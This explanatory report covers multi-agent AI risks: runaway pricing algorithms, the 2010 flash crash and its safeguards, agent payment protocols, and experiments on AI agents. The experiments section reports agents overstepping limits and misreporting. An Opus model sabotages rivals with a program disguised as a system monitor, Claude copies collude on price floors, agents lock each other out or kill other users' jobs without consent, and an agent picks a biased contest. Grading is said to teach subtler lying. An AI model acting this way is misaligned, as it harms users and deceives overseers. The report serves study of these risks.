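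Belrose had warned of something similar in 2023, arguing that too much training against manipulation can lead an AI to treat its own users as adversaries. She cited Microsoft's Bing Chat, which told a user that its rules mattered more than not harming them. If that is what happened in the Arena, training against hostile partners can make a model hostile as well as cautious. Punishing the behaviour directly is not an easy solution. Anderson expects that a model whose conduct is graded by another model will learn to lie and collude more subtly, as long as lying and collusion earn a high reward.

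The improvement in Opus 4.8 may also have been narrow. It had stopped lying to competitors in one simulation, but that honesty did not carry over to a later test involving a dispute between colleagues. Anthropic gave three copies of one model conflicting orders about which programming language to convert the same software into, and repeated this with several models. All the models began to sabotage their rivals. Opus 4.8 had a program that kept shutting down the others' work, and it planned to disguise the program as a harmless system monitor.

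Developer A can still guarantee a lot by working only on its own agent. If that agent never lies about a price, whatever messages it receives, then it won't lie about one to B's agent, and A doesn't need to know anything about B. An agent that refuses to join a cartel can also protect third parties, because it can undercut the sellers that do join. The main difficulty is making the agent follow such rules for every message that an unknown sender might send.

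An outcome that depends on both agents is harder to secure. In the cable crisis, the highest payoff either side can guarantee itself is 3, by acting immediately. Waiting could bring it 6 or only 2, and training one side's system cannot remove that risk. To get 6, each side needs some assurance about what the other will do, such as a promise to wait for as long as the other side waits.

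## Trading and pricing algorithms as precedents

Companies let their pricing and trading programs react to other companies' programs long before language models existed, usually with no guarantee of how either side would respond. These programs are much simpler than today's agents, so outsiders can often reconstruct step by step what went wrong. Financial regulators have also had more than fifteen years to try remedies.

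### The $23 million book

The two booksellers' programs mentioned earlier followed simple rules. In spring 2011, a researcher at Berkeley wanted a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book from 1992. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones. The blog post *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011) gives the new copies' prices as $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. Michael Eisen, who ran the researcher's lab, kept reloading the page until he worked out the pattern in the prices, which he describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

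Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a rival called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to undercut its rivals slightly. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and would have had to buy one to fill an order, so it needed a margin and relied on its many good reviews to attract a buyer at the higher price.

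Call bordeebook's price b. Profnath moves to 0.9983b, and bordeebook then moves to

1.270589 × 0.9983 × b ≈ 1.2684b

Each round therefore adds about 26.8%, and the price doubles roughly every three days. The number of rounds from $100 to the peak of $23,698,655.93 is

n = ln(23,698,655.93 / 100) / ln(1.2684) ≈ 12.376 / 0.2378 ≈ 52

At one round a day, that is a little over seven weeks. The $100 starting price is an assumption, but starting at $35.54 would add only four or five rounds. The rule fits the prices very closely, since ten rounds from $2,198,177.95 give a figure within $50 of the peak.

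If the two multipliers are u and v, then n rounds multiply the price by (uv)ⁿ, so the price stays bounded only if uv is at most 1. With profnath at 0.9983, bordeebook could safely have charged only 0.17% more than profnath, too little for a dealer who needs a margin. If the product is below 1, the price falls towards zero. A price ceiling in just one of the programs would have stopped the rise. If bordeebook's program had never gone above $200, profnath's would have stopped at $199.66. Eisen concluded that neither program had any such sanity check.

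Each program looks harmless against a fixed price. If the rival's price stays at $100, profnath's program settles at $99.83 and bordeebook's at $127.06. But a seller could also have run two copies of its program against each other. The table shows how much the price changes per round in each pairing.

| | Meets profnath's rule | Meets bordeebook's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Profnath's rule | −0.3% | +26.8% |
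| Bordeebook's rule | +26.8% | +61.4% |

Bordeebook's rule does worse in self-play than it did against profnath. On a logarithmic scale, the mixed pair's growth is exactly halfway between the two self-play results because each rule contributes only its own multiplier. The interaction effect I, as defined earlier, is therefore zero. Bordeebook could have found the fault on its own in an afternoon, although people often describe the episode as a freak result of two programs meeting.

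On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Four days later, Kent Anderson reported in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) that the price was back up to $237.19. The price was climbing again, but that figure doesn't fit the earlier pattern, so one of the sellers may have changed a setting.

### German petrol stations

Someone eventually noticed a textbook priced at $23 million, but a modest price increase could last much longer. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) looked for such an increase at German petrol stations, where pricing software based on machine learning became widely available in 2017. Because Germany publishes stations' prices, the software could track rivals closely and the researchers could track every station.

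However, they could not see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it using a method that two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain in an article of the same title. For each station, the team tracked four measures: the number of price changes a day, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how strongly its prices responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They found the week in which each measure changed most sharply and counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test. Most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software was reaching the market.

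Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, and their margins might have risen anyway. The team therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's headquarters may help its stations pay for new technology whatever the conditions at a particular station. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but the effect depended on which other stations nearby had adopted.

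| Local market | What happened to margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No increase |
| Two or three stations, only some adopt | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all adopt | Almost 40% above markets where none adopted |

The pattern suggests that competition weakened once every station's software was responding to the others. If the software only helped stations forecast demand, it should have helped stations without rivals too. In markets where all the stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, while its response to price rises did not change. A cut that rivals match at once wins few extra customers, so stations have less reason to make one.

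This is closer to a true interaction effect than the book was. A software company that tried its product at one station, among rivals without it, would have seen no rise in margins. Testing two copies together might have revealed the problem, but only if the stations in these markets used the same product, which cannot be determined from the study. If both stations bought from one supplier, the result comes from that supplier's product interacting with itself, and the supplier may even have pooled their data. If they bought from different suppliers, neither supplier could have found the problem by testing its own product alone. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to conduct a census of pricing software, partly to settle this question.

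The inference from price patterns has other weaknesses. A station can change its pricing habits because of a new manager, and software used cautiously may cause no visible break in the pattern. The use of brands is also open to doubt, because if a headquarters introduced a new pricing policy along with the software, the estimate would attribute the effects of both to the software. Clark and Ershov add that, to their knowledge, there is no direct evidence that any petrol brand or software firm did anything anticompetitive. A 40% rise in margin also means a much smaller percentage rise in the pump price, most of which covers fuel and tax.

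### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented failure took place within minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when US share indices that were already down by more than 4% fell another 5–6% and then recovered almost as quickly. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and for securities. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues later studied every trade in the market where the fall began.

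That market was for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was worth about $50,000. The E-mini trades only on one electronic exchange, run by CME Group in Chicago.

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it already owned. The program targeted a selling rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

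At first, other traders absorbed the selling, including high-frequency traders, who use programs to buy and sell within moments and try to hold very little. Kirilenko and colleagues put 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts in this group. These accounts made up about 34% of trading on the three previous days, but they never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, even on 6 May. Once the traders had bought as much as they wanted, they sold, often to each other, so the same contracts passed rapidly between them.

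Those resales counted as volume, and the fund's program set its pace by volume. Suppose other business comes to 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times before somebody keeps it. The program's sales then settle at

S = 0.09 × 10,000 / (1 − 0.09m)

per minute. This gives about 1,000 contracts if m is 1, about 1,600 if m is 5, and 9,000 if m is 10. If m is 12, there is no level at which sales settle, because 0.09 × 12 is more than 1. The booksellers' multipliers had the same problem. These figures are only an illustration, and the real order was limited to 75,000 contracts, but they show how a seller that watches volume and ignores price can speed up without any real buyer having arrived.

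By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Arbitrage traders, who profit from price differences between markets, had bought many E-minis and sold shares to offset them, which spread the fall to the stock market. Shortly before the low point, the high-frequency traders also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier. At 2:45:28, buyers' waiting orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level.

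At that moment, the exchange's safeguard paused trading for five seconds. The pause starts automatically when a chain of waiting orders would otherwise move the E-mini by more than six index points. Traders can enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades go through until the market reopens with an auction. Prices steadied on reopening and then rose. By 3:08, the E-mini had nearly returned to its level before the drop.

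Many individual shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 prices.

The most interesting result here is that the fast traders behaved much as usual during the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues compared how these traders' holdings moved with prices, second by second, on the three previous days and during the fall. They found no clear change, although they did find one among slower market makers. Someone who had studied those 16 accounts on 5 May would have had a good idea of how they would trade the next day, but could not have predicted the crash from this alone, because it also depended on how much everyone else tried to sell and how quickly.

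### The dispute over causes

CME Group (2010) rejected the emphasis on the fund's order. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's volume, and less than 9% of volume while the program ran. It also argued that the order was a legitimate hedge and that the selling mood was evident well before it. These are fair points, but the program was designed to sell 9% of volume, so its share doesn't show that it was harmless. The amount other traders were willing to hold matters more, and the high-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts.

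Kirilenko and colleagues list several rival accounts. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program never sent orders that would trade immediately, which would make it a more passive seller. Menkveld and Yueshen, who also studied its trades, found that half its sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately. They think the usual price link between E-minis and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down. Easley and colleagues found signs of unusually one-sided trading in the hours before the order.

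In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from London, with manipulating the E-mini by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the 2010 crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much he contributed to the crash remains disputed.

The regulators' findings and those of Kirilenko's team are not independent, because the official report relied partly on an early version of the team's paper, and some of the paper's authors had worked for the futures regulator. The team's data cover completed trades but not cancelled orders, and the team says its comparison of holdings and prices does not establish causation.

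Investigators had a record of every trade, with account numbers and times to the second, and experts still disagreed years later. An investigator trying to explain a failure between two companies' AI agents would normally have much less data.

The damage is also easy to overstate. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva, in an essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, cite the crash as a precedent for AI agents and put its cost at about $1 trillion. That figure can only be the fall in market value at the low point, and most of that value came back within the hour. The lasting losses fell on people who sold near the bottom, though the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades.

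### What regulators built

Regulators responded with four main kinds of safeguard.

Circuit breakers stop trading after a sharp price move. The E-mini already had one, but most individual shares had none that was coordinated across exchanges. From June 2010, the SEC had exchanges pause trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. The stock market as a whole also has circuit breakers, the first of which now stops trading when the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day.

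Price bands, which replaced the single-share circuit breakers from 2013, prevent trades at prices too far from a share's average over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the limit is normally 5% either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses.

Pre-trade checks examine an order before it reaches the exchange. Under a rule that the SEC adopted in November 2010, brokers must block orders that exceed a customer's credit limit or look like mistakes.

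The consolidated audit trail is a single record of orders and trades in US shares and options, linked to the customers behind them. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build it, and the work took most of the decade. It would help investigators follow an event across exchanges, but it doesn't cover futures, where the 2010 crash began.

The evidence that these safeguards work is encouraging but inconclusive. In 2010, prices recovered straight after the five-second pause, but we can't know whether they would have recovered without it. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of waiting orders stayed much lower than before. An advisory committee to the two regulators thought the pause had worked well. According to *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an article in the derivatives trade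 publication FOW, the committee also warned that five seconds might be too short if major news broke.

The safeguards' later record is similarly mixed. In March 2020, the market-wide circuit breakers stopped trading on four days of panic, and the market reopened each time. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, and the pauses made some funds harder to price. Kirilenko and colleagues mention another flash event, in US government bonds in October 2014, and suggest that such episodes may have become normal. The safeguards seem to have made crashes shorter and easier to repair without preventing them.

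A more basic limit of pre-trade checks is that they examine one order at a time. They can catch a typing error or a customer who is out of money, but they cannot detect whether thousands of acceptable orders will together cause a crash. CME Group said that its credit controls, order size limits and price bands all operated as designed on 6 May. The fund's program sold in small pieces, each of which could pass as a reasonable order.

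### What carries over to AI agents

The same arithmetic applies to any agents that react to each other's numbers. If a $1 increase by one agent leads the other to add u dollars, and a $1 increase by the other leads the first to add v dollars, a small change will grow if uv is more than 1. For the booksellers, u and v were constants that Eisen could work out from a web page. For a language model, they depend on the wording of the messages and on everything said earlier, so a test at $100 may be little help in predicting behaviour at $10,000. But a language model might well recognise that a textbook should not cost $3 million. A hard limit on price is still safer than relying on the model to do so, and one company can set it alone. A contract can also cap how strongly an agent responds.

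Market-wide pauses are harder to copy, because they depend on a central venue. Every E-mini order went through one exchange, so one rule could stop everybody. The worst prices appeared in shares, which traded on many exchanges. Agents that bargain through websites, email and direct connections are more scattered still. Boulanin and colleagues note that AI companies already have "circuit breakers" that call in a person when an agent crosses some threshold, but each company's breaker covers only its own agents. If developer A stops its agent, developer B's agent can carry on with the next customer. A marketplace with common rules could stop both, but its operator might not. Amazon let the booksellers' price climb for weeks, even though they were selling on a single venue.

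Circuit breakers and price bands also work only when there is a number to monitor. In the laptop sale, a marketplace could catch a runaway price by holding any refurbished laptop priced above $2,000 until a person had reviewed it. But the price doesn't change when the shop's agent reveals a customer's address, or when two agents leave each other with different ideas of what the warranty covers. A price band also wouldn't have stopped the agents that went looking for the imaginary contact list. An operator could instead track messages or spending per hour. These measures can reveal a loop, but a busy group of agents that is working properly may produce the same numbers.

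Pre-trade checks are easier to adapt. A payment company can refuse a purchase above the shopper's limit, much as a broker refuses an order, without knowing anything about the model behind the purchase. An audit trail is harder to adapt because it requires knowing whose account each order came from, and agents often don't disclose that they are AI.

Even when someone can stop the agents, a pause helps only if something changes before they restart. In the futures market, new buyers could enter orders during the five-second pause. If Amazon had paused the two booksellers' programs for a month, both would have resumed with the same rules and prices, and the prices would have kept climbing.

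Cancelling transactions is also less reliable for AI agents than on an exchange. An exchange can undo a bad trade by correcting its records and returning the money. A marketplace can similarly refund a laptop, but it can't retrieve the customer's address once another company's agent has passed it on.

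## How agents from different companies connect and pay

Agents from different companies usually have no central exchange to connect them, so they rely on protocols, which are published rules for how programs exchange messages. Without shared protocols, businesses would have to custom-build the connections between their agents (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026).

The laptop sale could use several protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) carries messages between agents. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) cover buying and paying. Card networks have added their own schemes for purchases by agents.

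### From discovery to a price

The app firm's agent first has to find the shop. Under A2A, the shop publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed location on its website that names the company behind the agent and explains how to connect and log in. The app's software goes down the card's list of connection methods and takes the first one it supports, or stops if it supports none (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026). Since version 1.0, the shop can also sign the card with a secret key (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026). A valid signature shows that the card came from the shop but doesn't prove which model the agent uses.

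The card also lists the shop agent's skills, with sample requests, and the app's agent reads this list to decide whether the shop can help. Ghumare fairly compares the samples to product copy, since the shop writes them and A2A doesn't test them. A2A's rules cover only the card's technical promises. For example, if the card doesn't offer push notifications, the shop's software must answer a request for them with an error.

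To start bargaining, the app's agent opens a task, which has an ID and a state such as "working", "input required" or "completed". Once the task has finished, the software rejects further messages to it. The agents send their offers as text or data inside the messages, and A2A has no rules for bargaining.

Each agent also uses tools on its own side. The seller's agent could look up the shop's stock and lowest price through an MCP server, a program that makes data or tools available to agents. The latest version of MCP follows the login standards that many companies already use, so the server can check that the agent is allowed to see the price list, but not that it quotes the prices honestly.

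### Signed mandates

Suppose the agents agree on a price of $560. The shop needs proof that the shopper allowed this purchase, and the company that holds her card details needs proof that she allowed the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* supplies both through mandates, which are digitally signed permissions.

The shop first sends a signed checkout, which sets out the order. A hash function turns the checkout into a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character. The app's agent puts this code into a checkout mandate for the shop and links a payment mandate to the same code for the card provider. The shop goes ahead only if the signatures are valid and

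hash(checkout the shop sent) = hash in the mandate

If the shopper is at her phone, she reviews and approves the final order on a trusted surface, a screen that no language model may control. If she will be away, she signs an open mandate in advance that sets limits, such as one refurbished laptop for at most $600, and identifies the key her agent will sign with. The agent later signs a closed mandate for the $560 order and sends both mandates. The shop and the card provider each check the order against the limits that concern them.

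AP2 requires ordinary deterministic code for these checks because it treats any agent in the exchange as a potential attacker. If the shop's agent persuades the app's agent to pay $700, the payment still fails.

Mandates don't solve every permission problem, though. In the server purchase described earlier, the buyer cut the spending limit partway through the negotiation. A mandate signed with the old limit would stay valid until it expired, unless somebody told the card provider to refuse it. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that leaves time for the task, but for a long negotiation that could still be days.

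AP2 also forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt has been rejected, because the agent could otherwise approve several orders under one permission. But this rule depends on the agent to follow it, and AP2 treats the agent as untrusted. A second shop can't tell from its own records that the first shop has already accepted the mandate. The card provider can more easily detect the reuse.

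### Payment and disputes

The card provider checks the payment mandate and then releases a payment credential. The shop's payment processor checks that the credential matches the order.

The shop could instead use ACP, which Stripe, OpenAI and Meta built, according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. The app's agent opens a checkout session, and the shop returns the full cart and total with every response, so the agent doesn't have to guess them. The agent then obtains a payment token with an allowance that sets the maximum amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry (Agentic Commerce Protocol, *Delegate payment*). Because the token is tied to one merchant, a thief could not spend it at another shop.

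Mastercard's Agent Pay also replaces the card number with a token and checks that the buyer authorised the agent (The Paypers, *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*). A companion product, Verifiable Intent, records what the buyer wanted. In November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The user reviews each purchase and approves it with a security check, such as a fingerprint scan, before the network issues a token (The Paypers, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*). Shops' fraud filters may still block legitimate agents, so OpenAI advises shops to set up their systems to recognise signed requests.

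Shoppers can't yet use the wallet when they are away from their phones. NDTV's *ChatGPT Can Now Shop And Pay For You* reports that OpenAI wants more safeguards before it lets people approve purchases in advance.

If something goes wrong under AP2, the parties have receipts as well as mandates. The shop issues a receipt for the checkout, and its payment processor issues one for the payment. An investigator can recompute the hashes, match the receipts to the mandates and establish what the shopper and each company saw. AP2 doesn't specify how to decide the dispute, how long the companies must keep the records or how to retrieve them. Users of ChatGPT Wallet rely on their card's existing protections, which cover eligible disputes such as claims over defective goods.

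### Versions, stewards and use

| Protocol | Steward | Version | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Agentic AI Foundation | 2026-07-28 | 400 million downloads of its software kits a month |
| A2A | Agentic AI Foundation | 1.0 (March 2026) | Support from more than 150 organisations |
| AP2 | FIDO Alliance | 0.2 | Early pilots |
| ACP | Built by Stripe, OpenAI and Meta | 2026-04-17 | Payment companies including Stripe and Adyen offer it |

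The MCP figure comes from Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The AP2 rating comes from *AP2*, a page by Lumar, a company that scans websites to see how ready they are for agents. Google created both A2A and AP2. It gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in 2025, and in August 2026 the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure login, where two working groups are still standardising it.

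None of these figures measures purchases. Downloads include every test and reinstallation, and an organisation can support a protocol without using it to trade. In late 2026, Mastercard's chief executive described the market as in its "early days", with volumes growing weekly but not yet significant. Eco, a vendor, reports that in March 2026 OpenAI retired Instant Checkout, the ChatGPT feature that launched alongside ACP, after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had gone live with it.

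The clearest example of agents from different companies connecting is on phones. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Tencent's WeChat is connecting over A2A to assistants from Huawei and other phone makers, so users can ask the assistant to send a WeChat message or start a call. The foundation promotes A2A and does not report how often people use this feature.

### Why A2A keeps agents opaque

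A2A has aimed since its early versions to let agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* explains that this protects private data and intellectual property. In the laptop sale, the shop's agent can see the lowest price it may accept, other customers' records and instructions that competitors might want to copy. If the shopper's agent could read the lowest price, it would offer exactly that. An attacker who could read the shop agent's instructions and list of tools would know what to attack. Opacity also lets the shop change its model without asking its trading partners to change anything.

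As a result, testers have only black-box access and struggle to trace a failed sale to its cause. The earlier rule that *n* clean runs put the rate of harm below about 3/*n* also assumes that the runs are independent and that the agent stays the same. If the shop's agent has a hidden memory of previous test purchases, 300 runs may provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent ones. If the shop changes its model after run 150, the result describes a mixture of two agents. The agent card has a version number, but the shop sets it and could rewrite the agent's instructions without updating the number.

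Requiring more openness in the protocol might not work, since the shop could refuse to use the protocol. Partners who want to share more can agree on an extension to A2A, such as a code that changes whenever the shop changes its model or instructions. If the shop generated the code honestly, testers would know when to restart their tests without having to read the instructions.

### An order that passes every check

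Two agents agree on format if each can read the other's messages. They agree on meaning if both use words to mean the same things, and on conduct if both accept the same rules, such as not inventing rival buyers. The protocols mostly settle format. For example, the sample allowance in the Agentic Commerce Protocol documentation gives a maximum amount of 10000 and lists the currency as US dollars. A program that counts in dollars and one that counts in cents can both read that number, but the first would allow a hundred times as much, so the two sides also have to agree on the unit.

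Reid and colleagues warn that a field such as "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things to two companies even when both use the same message format. The mismatch triggers no error, because each agent acts on its own interpretation. An attacker could also exploit the difference.

Suppose the shopper is flying out on Friday morning and needs the laptop, with a German keyboard, by Thursday. On Monday, the agents agree on an order that contains "deadline: Thursday". The shop's confirmation then lists the order as "authorised".

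| Field | What the app firm means | What the shop means |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | The laptop reaches the shopper | The laptop leaves the warehouse |
| Authorised | The bank has reserved the money, and the shopper can still cancel | The order is final, and custom work can begin |

Every check succeeds. The signature on the agent card is valid, and both sides use the same version of A2A. The price of $560 is within the $600 limit, the hashes match, and the payment credential matches the order. The task's status changes to "completed". The shop fits the German keyboard and hands the parcel to a courier on Thursday afternoon, but it arrives on Saturday, after the shopper has left.

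The app's agent might detect on Wednesday that the laptop hasn't shipped and try to cancel. A2A returns an error because nobody can cancel a completed task. ACP would not have helped, since the cancel step Adyen describes applies only to an active checkout session. The app's agent has to request a refund, which the shop refuses because it has already changed the keyboard.

The receipts prove that both sides accepted "deadline: Thursday", but not what either side meant by it. The shopper's remark that she was flying on Friday is in the app firm's logs, which the shop can't see. As in the earlier currency example, self-play would probably have missed the problem.

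AP2 partly addresses this by requiring anyone who adds a new type of limit to a mandate to define an algorithm for checking it. For a limit called "arrives by", the algorithm could make the shop's software compare the shopper's date with the arrival date in the checkout. Both companies would then use the same calculation instead of interpreting the wording separately. The check would still pass wrongly if the shop put the dispatch date in the arrival field.

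### What protocols could add

Reid and colleagues suggest several additions for marketplaces and other environments with common rules. The simplest is a shared vocabulary that defines terms such as "delivery" and "place order". It would probably have saved the laptop order if it had also defined "deadline" and "authorised". A shared vocabulary works best for terms that people can list in advance, but agents that bargain in ordinary language can introduce new ones at any time.

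Both agents could also send a structured acknowledgement of the terms before they commit, but this helps only if they state what the terms mean in practice. If both send back "deadline: Thursday", the messages match and the misunderstanding remains. Stating that the laptop will be at the shopper's address by 6 p.m. on Thursday would expose it.

Reid and colleagues also propose clearance periods, during which a principal can stop a purchase before it becomes final, and cancellation windows for high-value commitments. How well these work depends heavily on their length. A 24-hour period that began on Monday would have ended before the app's agent detected anything. A period that ran until dispatch would have let the shopper cancel on Wednesday, but the shop would have had to delay the keyboard work or risk doing it for nothing. Buyers' agents might also reserve goods at several shops and keep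 only the cheapest.

Another proposal is a shared log that no company can alter without the others noticing. Each company would sign the record of its own agent's actions, though Reid and colleagues point out that a signature proves only that the company committed itself to the record, not that the action happened. For the laptop order, the log would need to include what the shopper told her agent. This would settle what she meant by "deadline" but also give the shop her travel plans, the kind of disclosure that opacity is meant to prevent. AP2's specification suggests a smaller step, an automatic way to retrieve the checkout mandate during a dispute, but leaves it out of the current version.

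Some of the software needed for standard terms already exists. Stripe's *Adds the Orchestrated Commerce Agreements API to manage relationships* (2026) describes software that lets businesses create, confirm and end agreements with one another. Stripe introduced these agreements to set permissions for payment tokens. Companies could use a similar system to accept common definitions and cancellation terms before their agents start to bargain.

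Rules of conduct are harder to build into a protocol. Reid and colleagues suggest that contracts or marketplace terms should specify acceptable behaviour, which gives deployers a standard to design for and arbitrators a standard to apply. But breaches can be hard to detect. A mandate can block a $700 price, but it can't reveal that the shop's agent invented a rival buyer to raise the price from $540 to $560. Somebody would have to compare the agent's claim with the record of enquiries, which only the shop holds.

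## What experiments with AI agents show

No protocol stops an agent from inventing a rival buyer, so shoppers and shops need to know how often agents do such things. Researchers have plenty of evidence of lying, collusion and sabotage between agents, but in most of their experiments a model interacted only with copies of itself. News coverage tends to obscure this. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, reported that agents running on Grok committed 180 crimes in a simulated town and died out within four days. Each model had its own town, so the ranking in the headline reflects how models behave among copies of themselves. When Grok agents shared a town with models from three other companies, they broke the rules about a tenth as often.

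### Copies of one model

Anthropic put three to eight Claude agents into a Bertrand game, in which sellers offer the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. Every agent paid the same wholesale price and was told to maximise its own profit. In theory, such sellers undercut one another until the price barely covers their costs. When the agents had a private channel, one pointed out in the first round that a price war would hurt everybody's margin, and by round three they had agreed on price floors. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents exchanged no messages about a price agreement but still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings, much as rival German petrol stations matched price cuts.

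Anthropic doesn't report how far prices rose, and no other company's agent took part. A copy of Claude may find it easy to predict what other copies will charge. In Keppo and colleagues' markets, making one of two identical sellers impatient cut the price rise by more than half, so cartels may be less stable when the agents differ. But that difference came from the sellers' instructions, so the result doesn't show what a different model would have done.

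In one experiment, Anthropic ordered three copies of a model to convert the same software, each into a different programming language. It ran the experiment 120 times for each model, with four hours per run, and recorded how each conflict ended. In 98% of the runs with Mythos 5, all three agents agreed to a truce. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict either ended by force, such as when one agent locked the others out of the machine, or was never settled.

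Even the truces had a downside for the agents' users. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 settled the dispute with a contest over which language ran fastest. One agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but probably favour its own language. The losers accepted the result and abandoned the work their users had asked for. If those users had been three rival companies, two of them might have complained that their agents had given in without permission.

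The 98% figure is also a poor guide to how a mixed group would behave, because a truce needs all three agents to agree. If one of the three ran on Opus 4.6, it could keep fighting no matter what the two copies of Mythos 5 proposed. We would need a mixed run to learn whether the Mythos agents would patiently persuade it to stop or lock it out, as Mythos models often did before they made peace.

Separate agents can do badly even without conflict. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents whose users have different needs but could easily compromise. In their main task, between 4 and 16 researchers each ask an agent to complete a queue of computing jobs overnight. The jobs share a budget that is too small to cover them all. The agents learn how much a job matters only from what its owner says about deadlines and consequences. The score is the value of the finished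 jobs as a share of the best achievable total, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | One agent serves everyone | One agent per user, with messages | One agent per user, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

When each user had a separate agent, the agents together delivered less than half the value that a single agent could, partly because many of them did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that took any action fell from 82% to 25% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5. Adding an agent that had no jobs of its own and only directed the others improved the Claude teams' scores at every size.

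More messages don't always help either. In another task, patients' agents try to get urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. Teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81.0% of cases when they could share only the clinic's notes and calendar, and in 69.5% when they could also message each other. Better instructions made a larger difference, without any retraining. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending a call. The success rate of the team with messages then rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% that a single agent had achieved.

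The models in the study come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, but Paliskara and colleagues report each team's score under a single model's name. The gap in the table shows the effect of dividing users among agents, not of mixing developers. Still, the teams behaved differently enough to suggest what might happen in a mixed team. In the shared-budget task, agents on the GPT and Qwen models killed or shrank another user's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. If an Opus 5 agent shared a budget with a GPT agent, the Opus agent's user might lose jobs and get nothing back.

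That forecast assumes that both models would act as they do among their own copies, but an interaction effect can change how they act. It also depends on Claude Sonnet 5's judgements about which actions lacked consent, and the study came out of the fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops Claude. An independent judge should check the comparison before anyone relies on it.

### One town with four companies' models

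*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest comparison of mixed and unmixed groups. Ten agents lived for 15 days in a simulated town with more than 40 places to visit, live New York weather and news, and over 120 tools for actions ranging from voting to arson. Each agent had a role, such as engineer or conflict mediator, and had to keep up its energy to stay alive. The rules forbade theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents were able to commit all of them. They could also pass new laws with 70% of the vote, or vote to remove an agent.

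In each of four towns, all the agents ran on a single model. In a fifth town, with the same roles and starting conditions, three agents ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, three on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, two on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and two on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the share of each model's actions that were punches, thefts or arson.

| Model | Agents in the mixed town | Rate among its own copies | Rate in the mixed town |
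|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 0% | 0.04% |

The interaction effect defined earlier for a pair extends to a group. If w is the share of the mixed town's agents that run on a given model, then

I = sum over models of w × (rate in the mixed town − rate among its own copies)

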